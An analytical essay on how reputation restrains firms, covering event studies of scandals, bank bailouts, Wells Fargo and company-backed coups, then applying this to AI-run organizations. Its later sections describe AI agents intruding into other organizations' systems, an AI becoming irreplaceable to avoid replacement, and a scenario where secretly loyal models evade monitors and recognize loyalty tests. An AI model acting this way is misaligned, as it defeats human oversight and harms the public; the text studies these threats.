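The restraint condition assumes that an exposed firm loses all its future profit, but most firms survive a scandal. Their share prices give an estimate of the future business that investors expect them to lose. Some lose almost nothing, either because the people they harmed never traded with them or because their customers cannot go elsewhere.

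### Measuring what a scandal costs

An event study compares the change in a company's share price when news breaks with the change one would expect from the market's movement. If a share that normally moves with the market falls 11 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, the news probably explains the other 10 percentage points. Part of that loss reflects the fines and lawsuits investors expect. If the company falsified its accounts, another part corrects a price that was too high.

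*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates the correction with a company that has assets of 100 in its accounts and a market value of 1.5 times that amount. If managers overstate the assets by 10, the market value rises from 150 to 165. It falls back to 150 when the truth comes out, even if nobody trusts the company any less. Suppose it falls to 110 instead, and investors expect fines and settlements of 5. Those explain 5 of the 40 lost below 150, and the other 35 is the estimate of lost reputation.

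The study covers all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. News of the misstatements reduced market value by 38 percent on average for the 384 companies with enough data. Legal penalties explained about 9 percent of the total dollar loss, and the correction of the accounts explained about 25 percent. Lost reputation made up the other 67 percent, about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

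That last figure is what remains after the subtractions, so it includes costs such as managers' time spent on the investigation. It would be too high if the news also revealed that the business had poor prospects for other reasons. But Karpoff and colleagues counted each company's largest write-off during the case as part of the correction, even though some were unrelated to the fraud, which lowers the figure. About half the companies also failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and the study omits their later losses.

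For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the fraud was exposed. If an undetected company could keep the whole dollar, the fraud would pay only when the chance of exposure was below about 25 percent. Nobody knows that chance. Dividing the number of cases by the number of companies that corrected their accounts gives 40 percent, but many of the companies in those cases never corrected theirs. The managers responsible may also have sold their own shares before the loss.

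### Wronged customers and wronged strangers

American cases produce news for years, which makes their total effect hard to measure. British regulators used to make a single announcement, after finishing an investigation and setting the penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, collected these announcements from 2001 to early 2011. They excluded cases that had leaked or coincided with other news about the company, which left 40. Twenty-nine of the companies were financial firms.

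Share prices fell by an average of 1.68 percent over three days. Subtracting fines and compensation leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 percent of the company's value, about nine times the fines alone, or five times the fines and compensation together.

The average loss differed sharply depending on whom the company had harmed. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products, the reputational loss averaged 2.31 percent. In the other 14, the company had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. These companies had no significant reputational loss, although their fines were slightly larger relative to their value. Their shares rose a little, perhaps because investors were relieved that the companies had not cheated their customers.

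When a company has to stop a profitable abuse, it loses the profit, and that loss could be mistaken for lost reputation. Armour and colleagues therefore compared offenses that clearly raised profits with offenses that did not, such as failing to protect customers' data. Losses did not differ significantly between the two groups. This supports their interpretation that the losses reflect damaged reputation, though with only 26 cases the test could miss a moderate difference.

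Pollution usually harms people who buy nothing from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices fell by about the amount their legal penalties would explain. The study covered 478 violations, and first reports of an allegation reduced share values by 1.69 percent, according to Mirova's summary of the same title. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, extended it to newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty.

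| Offense | Whom it mainly harmed | Reputational loss compared with legal payments |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts, United States | Investors | 7.5 times |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | Customers or investors | 7.5 times |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | Third parties | No significant loss |
| Pollution, United States | Mostly third parties | No significant loss |

So reputation mainly protects people who can withdraw their trade. Everyone else depends on the law, and a VoxEU column on the British study concludes that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. Current fines may not do enough to restrain large companies. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found that penalties for pollution were not significantly related to the size of the company. A large company could then save more by polluting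 than a small one would, without facing a larger penalty.

Even a firm that wrongs its customers loses only part of its future business. In the American fraud cases, lost reputation came to very roughly a quarter of the company's value. If the firm with V at 95 faced the same proportional loss and certain exposure, reputation would deter misconduct that gained it up to about 24. At the British figure of 2.31 percent, reputation would deter only misconduct that gained it up to 2.2. A worse offense might cost more, since these losses reflect how investors reacted to what the firms had actually done.

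### Customers who can leave

Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) explains why the punishment depends on rivals. It starts from Bengt Holmström's argument that a monopolist with an excellent reputation will stop working hard because a failure barely changes what customers think of it, as in the model by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson.

With competition, customers consider whether a firm is better than its rivals, as well as whether it is good. Suppose that good firms always make an effort, which gives them a 90 percent chance of success, and that bad firms have a 70 percent chance. Customers at first think a firm is equally likely to be good or bad. After ten successes in a row, they are about 93 percent sure that it is good. If it then fails once, they are 80 percent sure, and they estimate that it has about an 86 percent chance of succeeding next time.

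A monopolist's customers would keep buying at a slightly lower price. But a rival with eleven straight successes has about an 89 percent chance of success, and if it charges the same price, every customer does better by switching. The first firm then loses all its customers over a difference of less than three percentage points. In Hörner's basic model, good firms work hard because customers leave after a single failure.

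This discipline is wasteful because good firms still fail one time in ten, and those that do lose everything through bad luck. It also depends on customers being able to switch firms freely, and Hörner points out that the basic model breaks down if switching costs anything. If a successful job is worth 100, a customer who leaves a firm that fails after ten successes gains about 2.7 on the next job. After twenty successes, the gain is only 0.28. A small switching cost would then keep the customer from leaving, so the most trusted firms are the first to escape punishment.

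### The monopolist's larger stake

A monopolist also has more profit to lose. If it earns 40 a year instead of 10 but is otherwise like the competitive firm with V at 95, its V is 380. Suppose exposure would take all of the competitive firm's business but only part of the monopolist's. The monopolist then has more at stake than the competitive firm only if it would lose over a quarter of its profit.

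Whether extra profit discourages cheating also depends on its source. A monopolist with four times as many customers as a competitive firm may also gain four times as much by cheating them, so its incentive to treat them well is no stronger. A monopolist that earns four times as much from each customer has more reason to treat each one well, as long as customers can stop buying.

A dominant firm can also use this stake in other markets. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, shows that a firm can extend its reputation to a new product only if it has a monopoly on at least one other product. Suppose a monopolist in payroll software starts selling bookkeeping under the same name. If customers would drop both products after being cheated on either, the firm would risk its payroll profit by selling bad bookkeeping. It can therefore credibly promise good quality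 at a lower price than specialist bookkeepers, who need a price premium to have enough to lose. Customers may benefit, but the firm also becomes harder to replace.

Restraint is therefore likely to be strongest somewhere between monopoly and fierce competition, where a firm has profits worth protecting and its customers can still leave. The British cases suggest that larger firms may suffer a smaller penalty. In the main estimates by Armour and colleagues, a company ten times as large as another had a reputational loss smaller by about 0.9 percent of its market value. They suggest that investors already know more about large companies, so an announcement surprises them less. The same pattern would appear if customers of large companies could not easily leave. The relationship disappeared in some versions of the analysis, so the evidence is weak.

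### Banks that governments would rescue

Lenders are a bank's trading partners too, and they can punish a reckless bank by charging it higher interest. But they have little reason to do so if they expect the government to repay them. A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that a government would probably rescue it.

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, in *The End of Market Discipline?*, studied American bonds that traded between 1990 and 2012. Riskier financial companies generally paid higher interest, but among the largest ones, the riskier companies did not. Large companies in other industries did not show this pattern, so the likely reason is that investors expected the largest financial companies to be rescued. These companies' annual borrowing rates were lower by roughly 0.3 percentage points on average as a result.

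Large banks' borrowing advantage may not be permanent. The US Government Accountability Office (2014), in *Expectations of Government Support*, compared large and small banks using 42 statistical models. All 42 showed that large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed the reverse for 2011 to 2013. Most predicted that the advantage would return if banks became as risky as they were in the crisis. Lenders seem to count on a rescue mainly when they think a bank might need one.

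German savings banks lost their government guarantees after a legal dispute in 2001. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that they then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers and reduced their average loan by 17 percent. German banks that had never had the guarantee made no such changes. The guarantee had apparently made the savings banks less careful even when they were healthy, whereas failing banks gamble because they have nothing left to lose.

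These findings concern risk, and a bank can be safe but dishonest. A rescue can affect honesty in two opposite ways. If it raises the bank's yearly chance of survival from 95 to 99 percent, V rises from 95 to 165 and the bank has more to protect. But if customers and lenders feel safe enough to stay after a scandal, and the bank loses only a tenth of its profit, it has only 16.5 at stake.

Some large banks have offended repeatedly. British regulators fined Bank of Scotland in February 2003 for mishandling savings schemes and again in January 2004 for breaching money-laundering rules. The Swiss bank UBS avoided prosecution in 2012 for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, by promising to commit no more crimes. In 2015 American prosecutors decided that its conduct in currency trading had broken that promise, and UBS pleaded guilty to the LIBOR offense. Four other large banks pleaded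 guilty to manipulating currency prices.

The convictions would automatically have barred the banks from some kinds of business, but the American securities regulator granted them waivers. Regulators, like customers, may find it hard to do without an important bank. But large banks have more employees who might break the rules and more officials watching them, so a count of their offenses can't show that they are less honest than small ones.

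### Wells Fargo after the false accounts

In September 2016 American authorities announced that Wells Fargo employees had opened about two million accounts without customers' permission, mostly to meet sales targets. The bank agreed to pay $185 million. The victims were its own customers, the story was simple, and almost everyone heard it, so reputation should have been unusually effective at disciplining the bank.

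The bank attracted fewer new customers. In October 2016 people opened 44 percent fewer checking accounts there than a year earlier. Most existing customers stayed, and the bank held more in deposits at the end of 2016 than at the end of 2015. Its profit was $22.9 billion in 2015 and $22.2 billion in 2017, though a change in tax law raised the 2017 figure.

A new customer can choose a different bank with no extra effort, while an existing one may have to move a salary, a mortgage and a dozen regular payments. The difference between the two groups fits Hörner's warning about switching costs better than it fits an expected rescue. Deposit insurance may also have contributed, because most customers would have recovered their money even if the bank had failed.

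The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, imposed the harshest penalty. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank had improved its controls. The limit lasted until June 2025. By the end of 2024 the assets of JPMorgan Chase, a rival, had grown by more than half. The limit let the Federal Reserve punish Wells Fargo without closing it or disrupting its customers' accounts.

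Wells Fargo went on to pay $1 billion in 2018 over car insurance and mortgage fees, and $3 billion in 2020 over the false accounts. In 2022 regulators ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. These penalties show that several kinds of mistreatment had gone on for years in a business that depended on repeat customers. They don't prove that the bank ignored the first scandal, because much of the misconduct had begun before 2016.

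### When nobody can replace an AI-run organization

An AI-run organization could become indispensable by ordinary means. A hospital might let it manage patient records, then staffing, then purchasing, until nobody at the hospital knew how to do these jobs. If switching suppliers would cost the hospital 30 and the interest rate is 5 percent, the hospital would accept service worth up to 1.5 less each year rather than leave. The organization could serve the hospital perfectly until then, so the hospital could not use its record to predict worse service later.

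Let f be the share of its future profit that an exposed organization would lose. The restraint condition becomes

g ≤ qfV.

If an organization has a V of 380, is certain to be exposed and would then lose 5 percent of its customers (f), it would defect for any gain above 19. If it would lose half its customers instead, it would pass up gains of up to 190. Customers can raise f by regularly using a second supplier and insisting on records that other systems can read. This costs them money every year, and each customer may prefer to let the others pay to keep the second supplier in business.

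A government might also rescue an AI-run organization whose failure would stop payments or hospital supplies. It could still put a different AI system in charge, just as the American government replaced the chief executive of the insurer AIG when it rescued the company in 2008. A system that wanted to stay in control would then have something to lose, even if the organization could not fail. The threat is believable only if another system can take over, so a system would be safe from replacement if it alone understood the organization's software. Governments could require practice handovers before they are needed.

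None of these measures protects strangers. If an AI-run organization breaks into the computers of a company that has never dealt with it, the organization's own customers may have no reason to leave, and may even benefit from what it took.

### Developers' revenue after the 2026 intrusions

The AI developers whose models entered other organizations' computers in 2026 offer only a weak test, because people still run these companies, but their customers did have to decide whether to keep trusting them. In mid-August, about a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the *Business Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $40 billion. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion.

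These reports contain no evidence that customers left. But nobody has audited the figures, and a rise of as much as 75 percent in about seven weeks is so large that the two figures may measure different things. Reuters cited a single source who said Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions only on July 30, so that figure reflects almost nothing of what customers did afterwards.

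There is also no control group. Demand for AI was growing quickly and OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model in September, so its revenue might have risen faster without the attack. Hugging Face was also in much the same position as the third parties in the British cases, since it was not attacked for buying OpenAI's services. Harming those third parties did not significantly damage the offending companies' reputations. One would expect revenue to rise if customers care mainly about how a developer treats them, and the rise does not show how they would react if the developer's agents robbed them.

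A better test would use a service that lets companies switch between several developers' models by changing one setting. Researchers could compare each model's share of the work before and after its developer disclosed an incident, with models whose developers had disclosed nothing as the control group. Those models might also lose business if customers came to distrust AI in general, so the researchers would need to track total use. They could separate incidents that harmed customers from incidents that harmed strangers, and customers who could switch at once from those who had built their systems around one model. If reputation works as it did in the British cases and in Hörner's model, the largest losses should follow incidents that harmed customers who were free to leave.

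## When companies helped to overthrow governments

Customers could not easily leave Wells Fargo, but the Federal Reserve could still limit its growth. By contrast, a company that helps to overthrow a government may gain influence over the people who would otherwise punish it. Companies or their owners took part in four well-known overthrows, in Bengal, Hawaii, Guatemala and Chile. These are the closest historical cases of organizations weighing their reputation against a lasting gain in power. Governments also had their own reasons to act, so historians still argue about how much the companies mattered.

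### The East India Company in Bengal

In the 1750s the English East India Company, which belonged to shareholders in London, bought more than half of its Asian goods in Bengal. It traded there with the permission of the province's ruler, the nawab. A new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected when the Company strengthened its fortifications, and in June 1756 he captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook the town with help from the Royal Navy. The Company signed a peace treaty with the nawab in February 1757 and overthrew him within five months.

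Bankers and commanders at the nawab's court wanted to replace him with one of his generals, Mir Jafar, and Clive joined their plot. Mir Jafar promised the Company 10 million rupees as compensation for its losses, along with large gifts for its officers. If the plot failed, the Company could lose its most valuable trade. At Plassey in June, about 3,000 Company and royal troops faced an army perhaps fifteen times as large, but much of that army stood aside on Mir Jafar's orders. Clive received £234,000 in gifts.

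The Company deposed Mir Jafar in 1760 when he could not keep up his payments, then fought his successor, who resisted its demands. In 1765, after the Company had defeated him and his allies, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive expected these to bring in about £1.65 million a year after expenses. The Company could now use the taxes to buy Bengal's goods and to pay for an army that no ruler in the province could defeat.

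Some historians think the Company's men planned a conquest, while others think they joined a court conspiracy in order to protect their trade and enrich themselves. The directors in London did not order the overthrow. Letters took six months or more to reach India, and the directors often complained about the cost of the wars. Like executives whose shares have already vested, officers could collect their gifts at once and go home, leaving the Company to bear any damage to its name.

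Parliament acted slowly. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year from the Company. A famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770, and a financial crisis left the Company asking for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 then began to bring the Company's rule under public control, and a 1784 act put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament also investigated Clive but ended up praising his services to the country.

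The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and had to stop trading after 1833. It continued to govern until 1858, 101 years after Plassey, when the Crown took over after a great rebellion. Its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock.

### Sugar and the Hawaiian monarchy

From 1876, Hawaiian planters, many of them from American families, could sell sugar in the United States without paying duty. An 1890 American law abolished the duty for other foreign growers too, and gave growers in the United States a subsidy of two cents a pound. Hawaii's planters lost their advantage, and annexation would have qualified them for the subsidy.

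In January 1893 Queen Liliuokalani tried to introduce a constitution that would restore powers an armed group had forced her predecessor to give up. A committee of thirteen men, mostly lawyers and businessmen, set out to depose her, risking trial for treason. The American minister in Honolulu, John Stevens, sympathized with them and had a warship land 162 sailors and marines. The queen surrendered under protest, hoping that the US government would restore her to the throne.

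President Grover Cleveland's investigator blamed Stevens for the overthrow. Cleveland refused to annex the islands and asked the new government to restore the queen. It declined, and he did not use force. A Senate committee then largely cleared the Americans involved. The next president, William McKinley, annexed Hawaii in 1898, during a war with Spain that had made a Pacific naval base more valuable.

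Historians disagree about how much the sugar industry contributed to the overthrow of the Hawaiian monarchy. Claus Spreckels, the most powerful sugar magnate in Hawaii, opposed annexation because American law would threaten the labor contracts that plantations relied on. Those contracts did become unenforceable in 1900, but the planters faced no other penalty. Congress apologized to Native Hawaiians in 1993 but offered no compensation.

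### United Fruit in Guatemala

United Fruit, an American banana company, was Guatemala's largest private landowner and controlled its main railway. Under a 1952 land reform law, President Jacobo Árbenz's government took nearly 400,000 acres of the company's unused land. For the first large block, the government offered bonds worth about $3 an acre, the value United Fruit had declared for tax. The American State Department demanded about $75 an acre on the company's behalf.

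United Fruit paid for a publicity campaign that described Guatemala to Americans as a communist foothold, and it lobbied officials in Washington. In 1952 it also agreed to help ship weapons for a CIA plot, but the State Department stopped the plot. The company risked losing its remaining land and its railway if the campaign failed, but it had already lost so much that holding back would have done little to protect them.

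President Dwight Eisenhower approved a new CIA operation in 1953 to overthrow Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz. The following June a few hundred Guatemalan exiles crossed the border, with support from CIA aircraft and a propaganda radio station. They won little ground, but Árbenz resigned because his officers, who feared an American invasion, would not fight for him. The new government gave United Fruit its land back.

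*Bitter Fruit* (Schlesinger and Kinzer, 1982) gave United Fruit a central part in the overthrow of Árbenz. *Shattered Hope* (Gleijeses, 1991) argued that American leaders acted mainly from fear of communism. The Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopoly five days after Árbenz resigned, which supports Gleijeses's view. A 1958 settlement made the company set up a competitor out of its own assets. This was its heaviest penalty in those years, but it was for conduct in the banana trade, not for the coup.

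### ITT in Chile

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate, owned 70 percent of Chile's telephone company and valued its investment at $153 million. Salvador Allende, a socialist, ran for president in 1970, promising to nationalize major industries. ITT had spent decades building its reputation in Chile. According to *Reputation and Political Legitimacy* (2013), a foreign firm can improve its reputation by bringing influential local people into its business, but the same ties can later ruin that reputation if the country changes. If this had happened to ITT by 1970, the company had less goodwill in Chile left to protect.

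Before the election, ITT passed about $350,000 to Allende's conservative rival, with CIA advice on how to do it. After Allende won the most votes, ITT offered the American government up to $1 million to help stop Chile's Congress from confirming him, but nobody took the money. A CIA official then proposed that American firms damage the Chilean economy by cutting off credit and supplies. ITT's executives declined because they thought it would not work. In October 1971, after Chile had taken over the running of the telephone company, ITT sent the White House an 18-point plan to ensure that Allende did not survive the next six months.

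The American government did far more than ITT. The Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) describes how the CIA tried to start a military coup in 1970 at President Richard Nixon's request. The CIA also secretly spent $8 million in the three years before the coup of September 1973, more than twenty times what ITT gave Allende's rival. Senate staff found no evidence of direct covert American involvement in the 1973 coup, though American intelligence officers had stayed in touch with Chilean officers who were plotting. Historians still disagree about how far American pressure brought Allende down and how far Chile's own economic crisis and political divisions did.

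ITT is the only company of the four whose plotting became public while its target was still in power. In March 1972 the American newspaper columnist Jack Anderson published its internal papers. Allende's government broke off talks about compensation and moved to expropriate the telephone company. The Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), the US government agency that had insured the investment, refused ITT's claim.

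Exposure had therefore made ITT lose both its likely sources of compensation, but only for a time. In *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation Sud America v. Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1974), the arbitrators ruled in the company's favor. Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims with OPIC* reports a package of $135.2 million for ITT's shares in the telephone company and loans to it, partly in notes that OPIC bought or guaranteed. This was about 88 percent of what ITT said the investment was worth. OPIC also agreed to return $4 million in premiums. Prosecutors later charged two ITT executives with lying to the Senate, then dropped the charges.

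### What investors expected from secret coups

In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) used share prices to infer what companies hoped to gain from coups, where historians usually rely on letters and memoirs. They used declassified documents to find the dates on which American officials had secretly authorized coups, including those in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile. They followed multinational companies that had lost property to those governments and stood to get it back, and measured how much more each share price rose than the market's movement would explain.

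Share prices rose after the secret authorizations, before the public could have known of them. A company that had lost all its property to nationalization gained an average of 9 percent over four days and more than 13 percent over sixteen. Proportionally, a company that had lost a fifth of its property would have gained about 2 percent in the first four days. Dube and colleagues also found that the secret authorizations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups did.

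Somebody who knew about the plans must have traded on them or told others, unless the rises were chance. Chance is a concern with so few authorizations, so the study used statistical tests designed for small samples. It found no such rise for the operations against Cuba, which were widely publicized and badly carried out. This fits the view that investors were reacting to secret information they found credible.

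A share price reflects the chance of success as well as the prize. If an authorization raised the chance of a successful coup by 30 percentage points, a 13 percent rise implies that success was worth about 43 percent of the company's value. For the firm with V at 95, that is a prize of about 41, which is large for a company but far smaller than the prizes of 950 or 9,500 in the earlier examples of lasting power. Most of these companies wanted their property back and did not expect to govern.

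The rise in share prices also reflects any losses investors expected from a scandal. Those who bought evidently thought the companies would gain more from a coup than they would lose. But they may have expected any company involvement to stay secret, or have known that a company had none. The prices measure what companies stood to gain from decisions made in Washington, so they cannot show how much reputation a company would have sacrificed to bring about such a decision.

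### Reputation or lack of means

Four famous cases make this behavior look more common than it is. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 1,500 foreign firms that governments in developing countries forced to give up property between 1960 and 1976. Hardly any of them are known to have helped plan a coup. Some may have tried secretly, but most firms with a motive apparently did not.

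Failures are also easier to forget. In December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, an administrator for Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, led about 600 men into the gold-rich Transvaal to support a rising that Rhodes had helped to plan. The rising collapsed, and the Transvaal's forces captured the raiders within days. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister of the neighboring Cape Colony, and Jameson went to prison, but the plotters lost much less than everything they had. The company governed its own territory until 1923, and Jameson became prime minister of the Cape in 1904.

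If fear for their reputations held other firms back, the companies that acted should have had little reputation to lose. That may have been true of ITT in Chile, but the scandal could have hurt its business in dozens of other countries. Access to force set the four apart. The East India Company had its own army, the men in Honolulu had a friendly American minister with a warship in the harbor, United Fruit had allies high in the American government, and ITT had a former head of the CIA on its board. This suggests that most firms lacked the means, though firms with such connections may also have been unusually ready to use them.

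ITT's one recorded refusal supports this reading, since its executives rejected the CIA's economic plan as impractical. ITT also took risks even though its insurance gave it less reason to, as it had claimed $95 million from OPIC, about three fifths of the value of its investment.

Reputation did affect how the companies acted. United Fruit presented its quarrel over land as a defense against communism, and ITT passed its money through intermediaries. They would not have needed this concealment if exposure could not have hurt them. But secrecy lets a firm reduce the chance of exposure without giving up its plan, so it can value its reputation highly and still help to overthrow a government.

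The penalties also came too late to deter much. At the discount factor of about 0.905 used in the earlier examples, a loss sixteen years away, the gap between Plassey and the Regulating Act, is discounted to a fifth of its size. A loss 101 years away is discounted to almost nothing. The people who suffered most, such as Bengali taxpayers and Guatemalan peasants, were not the companies' customers, and firms that harm third parties seldom lose much trade.

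A fair test would compare companies that had lost similar amounts of property and had equally good connections, but differed in how easily their customers could boycott them. If the companies that were easier to boycott plotted less often, reputation would be the likely reason. The known cases are too few for such a comparison. They show that concern for reputation did not always stop a company that had both a motive and the means, but they do not show that reputation is useless.

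### Plots that need fewer people

Most of these plots needed soldiers, clerks and sailors, any of whom could have refused or talked. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems could remove this obstacle by doing the work themselves. It describes three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, which would pass to every institution that used them. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons.

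Replacing people with AI systems could make a plot much easier to keep secret. If a plot needs twenty people and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, it has a 36 percent chance of staying secret. If AI systems that wouldn't report it replaced seventeen of them, the chance would rise to 86 percent. But if those systems were all copies of one model, and that model would refuse to help with a coup, none of them would help.

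Soldiers' refusals to fight have sometimes helped to bring governments down, however. The nawab's commanders stood aside at Plassey, and Árbenz fell because his officers would not fight. An army of AI systems that reliably obeyed the lawful government would have been harder to turn against either ruler. AI systems would endanger a government if they obeyed someone else or had aims of their own.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario about the second of Davidson and colleagues' dangers. In 2027 the chief executive of a leading AI company fears that the government will take control of the company. He consults a model that never refuses requests and keeps no record of conversations. Copies of this model could secretly make all the company's later models loyal to him, but monitoring systems prevent this. He tells a few submissive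 employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs to switch the monitors off.

The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the committee relies on a model that is already loyal to the chief executive. Each model passes this loyalty on to its successor. The company persuades the government to put all the country's AI computing into one project, which removes its American rivals. The rivals' executives distrust the chief executive and insist on testing his model for hidden loyalties, but the model recognizes the tests and passes them. By the end, he can dictate policy without being president or staging a violent coup.

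His bad reputation among his rivals does not stop him, because officials dismiss their warnings as envy. His model writes his speeches, promotes flattering stories about him on social media and secretly sabotages his competitors. In the story, he uses his power to shape his reputation, so it no longer limits him. This goes further than United Fruit's publicity campaign, which changed opinion about Guatemala but could not control what newspapers printed.

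This scenario depends on strong assumptions and is not evidence that such a takeover is likely. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, and AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive wants power and acts to get it. The team's personal guesses, which are not based on past cases, range from 2 to 20 percent for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over.

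The story contains one restraint that does not depend on reputation. A chief executive who cannot inspect a model's goals cannot be sure that it is loyal to him, because a model that was using him for its own ends would behave the same way until it no longer needed him. He would risk losing everything to his accomplice, much as Mir Jafar lost his throne to the company that had given it to him.

An AI system that ran an organization and had its own aims would have this doubt about an accomplice only if it distrusted its copies. It would still need some way to use force, as the companies did. Governments might voluntarily give it one by letting it write their weapons software, as happens in the scenario, or by relying on it to run their offices. Each such contract would bring it closer to the point where an attempt becomes worthwhile.

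The proposed safeguards therefore try to restore the need for other people's consent. AI Futures Project recommends tamper-proof monitoring of everyone who works at the leading AI companies, including chief executives. It also recommends that the most capable models follow a published set of rules even when used inside the companies, so that no unmonitored model is available to help a plotter. Ideally, no single person or AI system would understand the whole monitoring system. The team thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could achieve this, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing the wrong goals.
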